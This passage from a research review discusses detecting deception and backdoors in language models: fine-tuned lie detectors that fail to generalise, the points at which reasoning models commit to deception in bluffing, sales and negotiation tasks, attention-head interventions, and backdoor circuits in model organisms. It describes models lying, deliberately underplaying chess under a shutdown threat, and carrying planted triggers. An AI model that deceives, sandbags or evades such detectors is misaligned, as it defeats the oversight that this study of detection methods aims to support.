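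The setting remains artificial in other ways. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that their tag is a simple string and that their method requires knowing it in advance. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't prepare matched prompts for a trigger they haven't found.

### Whether a learned signal is more than surface form

Another check is to test a detector on new settings, where it should fail if it has learned only surface features of the setting it was trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this for deception in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which open models contradicted beliefs they had stated under neutral questioning, denied abilities or misrepresented their reasoning. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied.

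Training the detectors on half the types of lie raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. On the other half, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on more types didn't help. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. For example, training on models that denied an ability involving ASCII helped detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

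Some of the published examples contain obvious confounds. In one chess example, the prompt that produced the lie included a threat to shut the model down for playing too well, while the prompt for the truthful answer did not. In another setting, a star marked the wrong answer that the model then defended. A detector could use the threat or the star without representing dishonesty. This fits the contests between pairs of features on Qwen3-1.7B, where lying was among the weakest.

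Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations. About a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, and some supposed lies may have been confusion or role-play. A model may also lack access to the reason for its own answer, in which case training on its reports would not teach it to detect the lie. The researchers didn't examine the detectors' internals, so the features these models learned are still unknown.

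In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) controlled the prompt more tightly. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception could help them: a bluffing card game, maze guidance, investment advice, car sales and a job negotiation. No prompt told the models to deceive, and fixed rules determined which outcomes counted as deceptive. They kept one honest and one deceptive attempt from the same starting situation, so a difference in the prompt couldn't explain the label.

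They then looked for the sentence at which a model became committed to deception. For each chosen point in its reasoning, they kept the text so far, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended deceptively. They classed a sentence as a commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Classifiers trained on four situations had to identify such sentences in the fifth, with these AUROC scores across the four models:

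| Information available to the classifier | AUROC in the new situation |
|---|---|
| Words, best result | 0.544 |
| Final-layer activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention patterns | 0.641–0.729 |

The most useful attention features measured how much the model attended to the current sentence relative to earlier text, and how this changed between sentences. Word features hardly transferred, so the signal is more than shared vocabulary.

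These scores are close to the 0.70 to 0.75 that Hopkins and colleagues count as a failure. The verdicts differ partly because of the baselines. Merrill and Srivastava's features beat a word-based classifier that was near chance, whereas the lie detectors had to beat a model that could already recognise some lies when asked. The tasks also differ too much to compare the numbers directly.

Attention features predicted commitments to honesty about as well (0.660 to 0.711). Some of the signal may therefore reflect reaching a decision of any kind, which would explain why it transfers between situations with little in common.

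The intervention is stronger evidence. Merrill and Srivastava used only the card game to select between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's attention heads. They then replaced these heads' activations on a deceptive sentence with their activations on an honest alternative that followed the same text. This reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Replacing the activations of random heads usually changed the probability by less than 15%, though the change reached about 27% in one model.

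Activations from unrelated deceptive passages had less effect than activations from the honest alternative, but the unrelated passages also differed in context. A different deceptive sentence following the same text would have been a better control, because it would show how much of the drop came from inserting any competing sentence. In a small test on one model, steering the selected heads reduced deceptive outcomes from 63.0% to 51.9%, which suggests that the heads influence behaviour as well as the probability of a particular sentence.

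The labels also don't separate mistakes from deception. In the maze, any move off the shortest route counts as deception, so a model that misreads the map gets the same label as one that prolongs the journey for money.

### What a simple organism is good for

Critics of model organisms mostly object to using them as stand-ins for ordinarily trained models. Simple organisms have a clear advantage for testing a method, because researchers can compare the components a circuit search returns with a known right answer, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Masiak and colleagues, for example, could count how many of their circuit's latents lay in the planted set and compare that with chance. Small organisms also need little enough compute to train repeatedly, with different seeds and alongside matching models trained on clean data.

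A success on an organism shows that the method can find this kind of mechanism under these conditions. A failure is harder to interpret. A method that misses a fixed tag with a fixed response is unlikely to find a subtler trigger, but Wang and colleagues' logit lens results leave open the possibility that damage to the organism caused the failure.

A circuit found in a model organism shows one way that model can produce the behaviour, but ordinary training might lead to a different or less compact circuit. For example, training on the same backdoor data produced far larger circuits with ordinary LoRA than with TopKLoRA.

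To extend the claim, researchers should first find a similar mechanism in model organisms made with several training recipes. They should then intervene on the corresponding components in a model that shows the behaviour without having been trained for it. If the behaviour weakens much more than it does after interventions on random components from the same layers, that is evidence of a shared mechanism. Otherwise, the circuit may be specific to the model organism.
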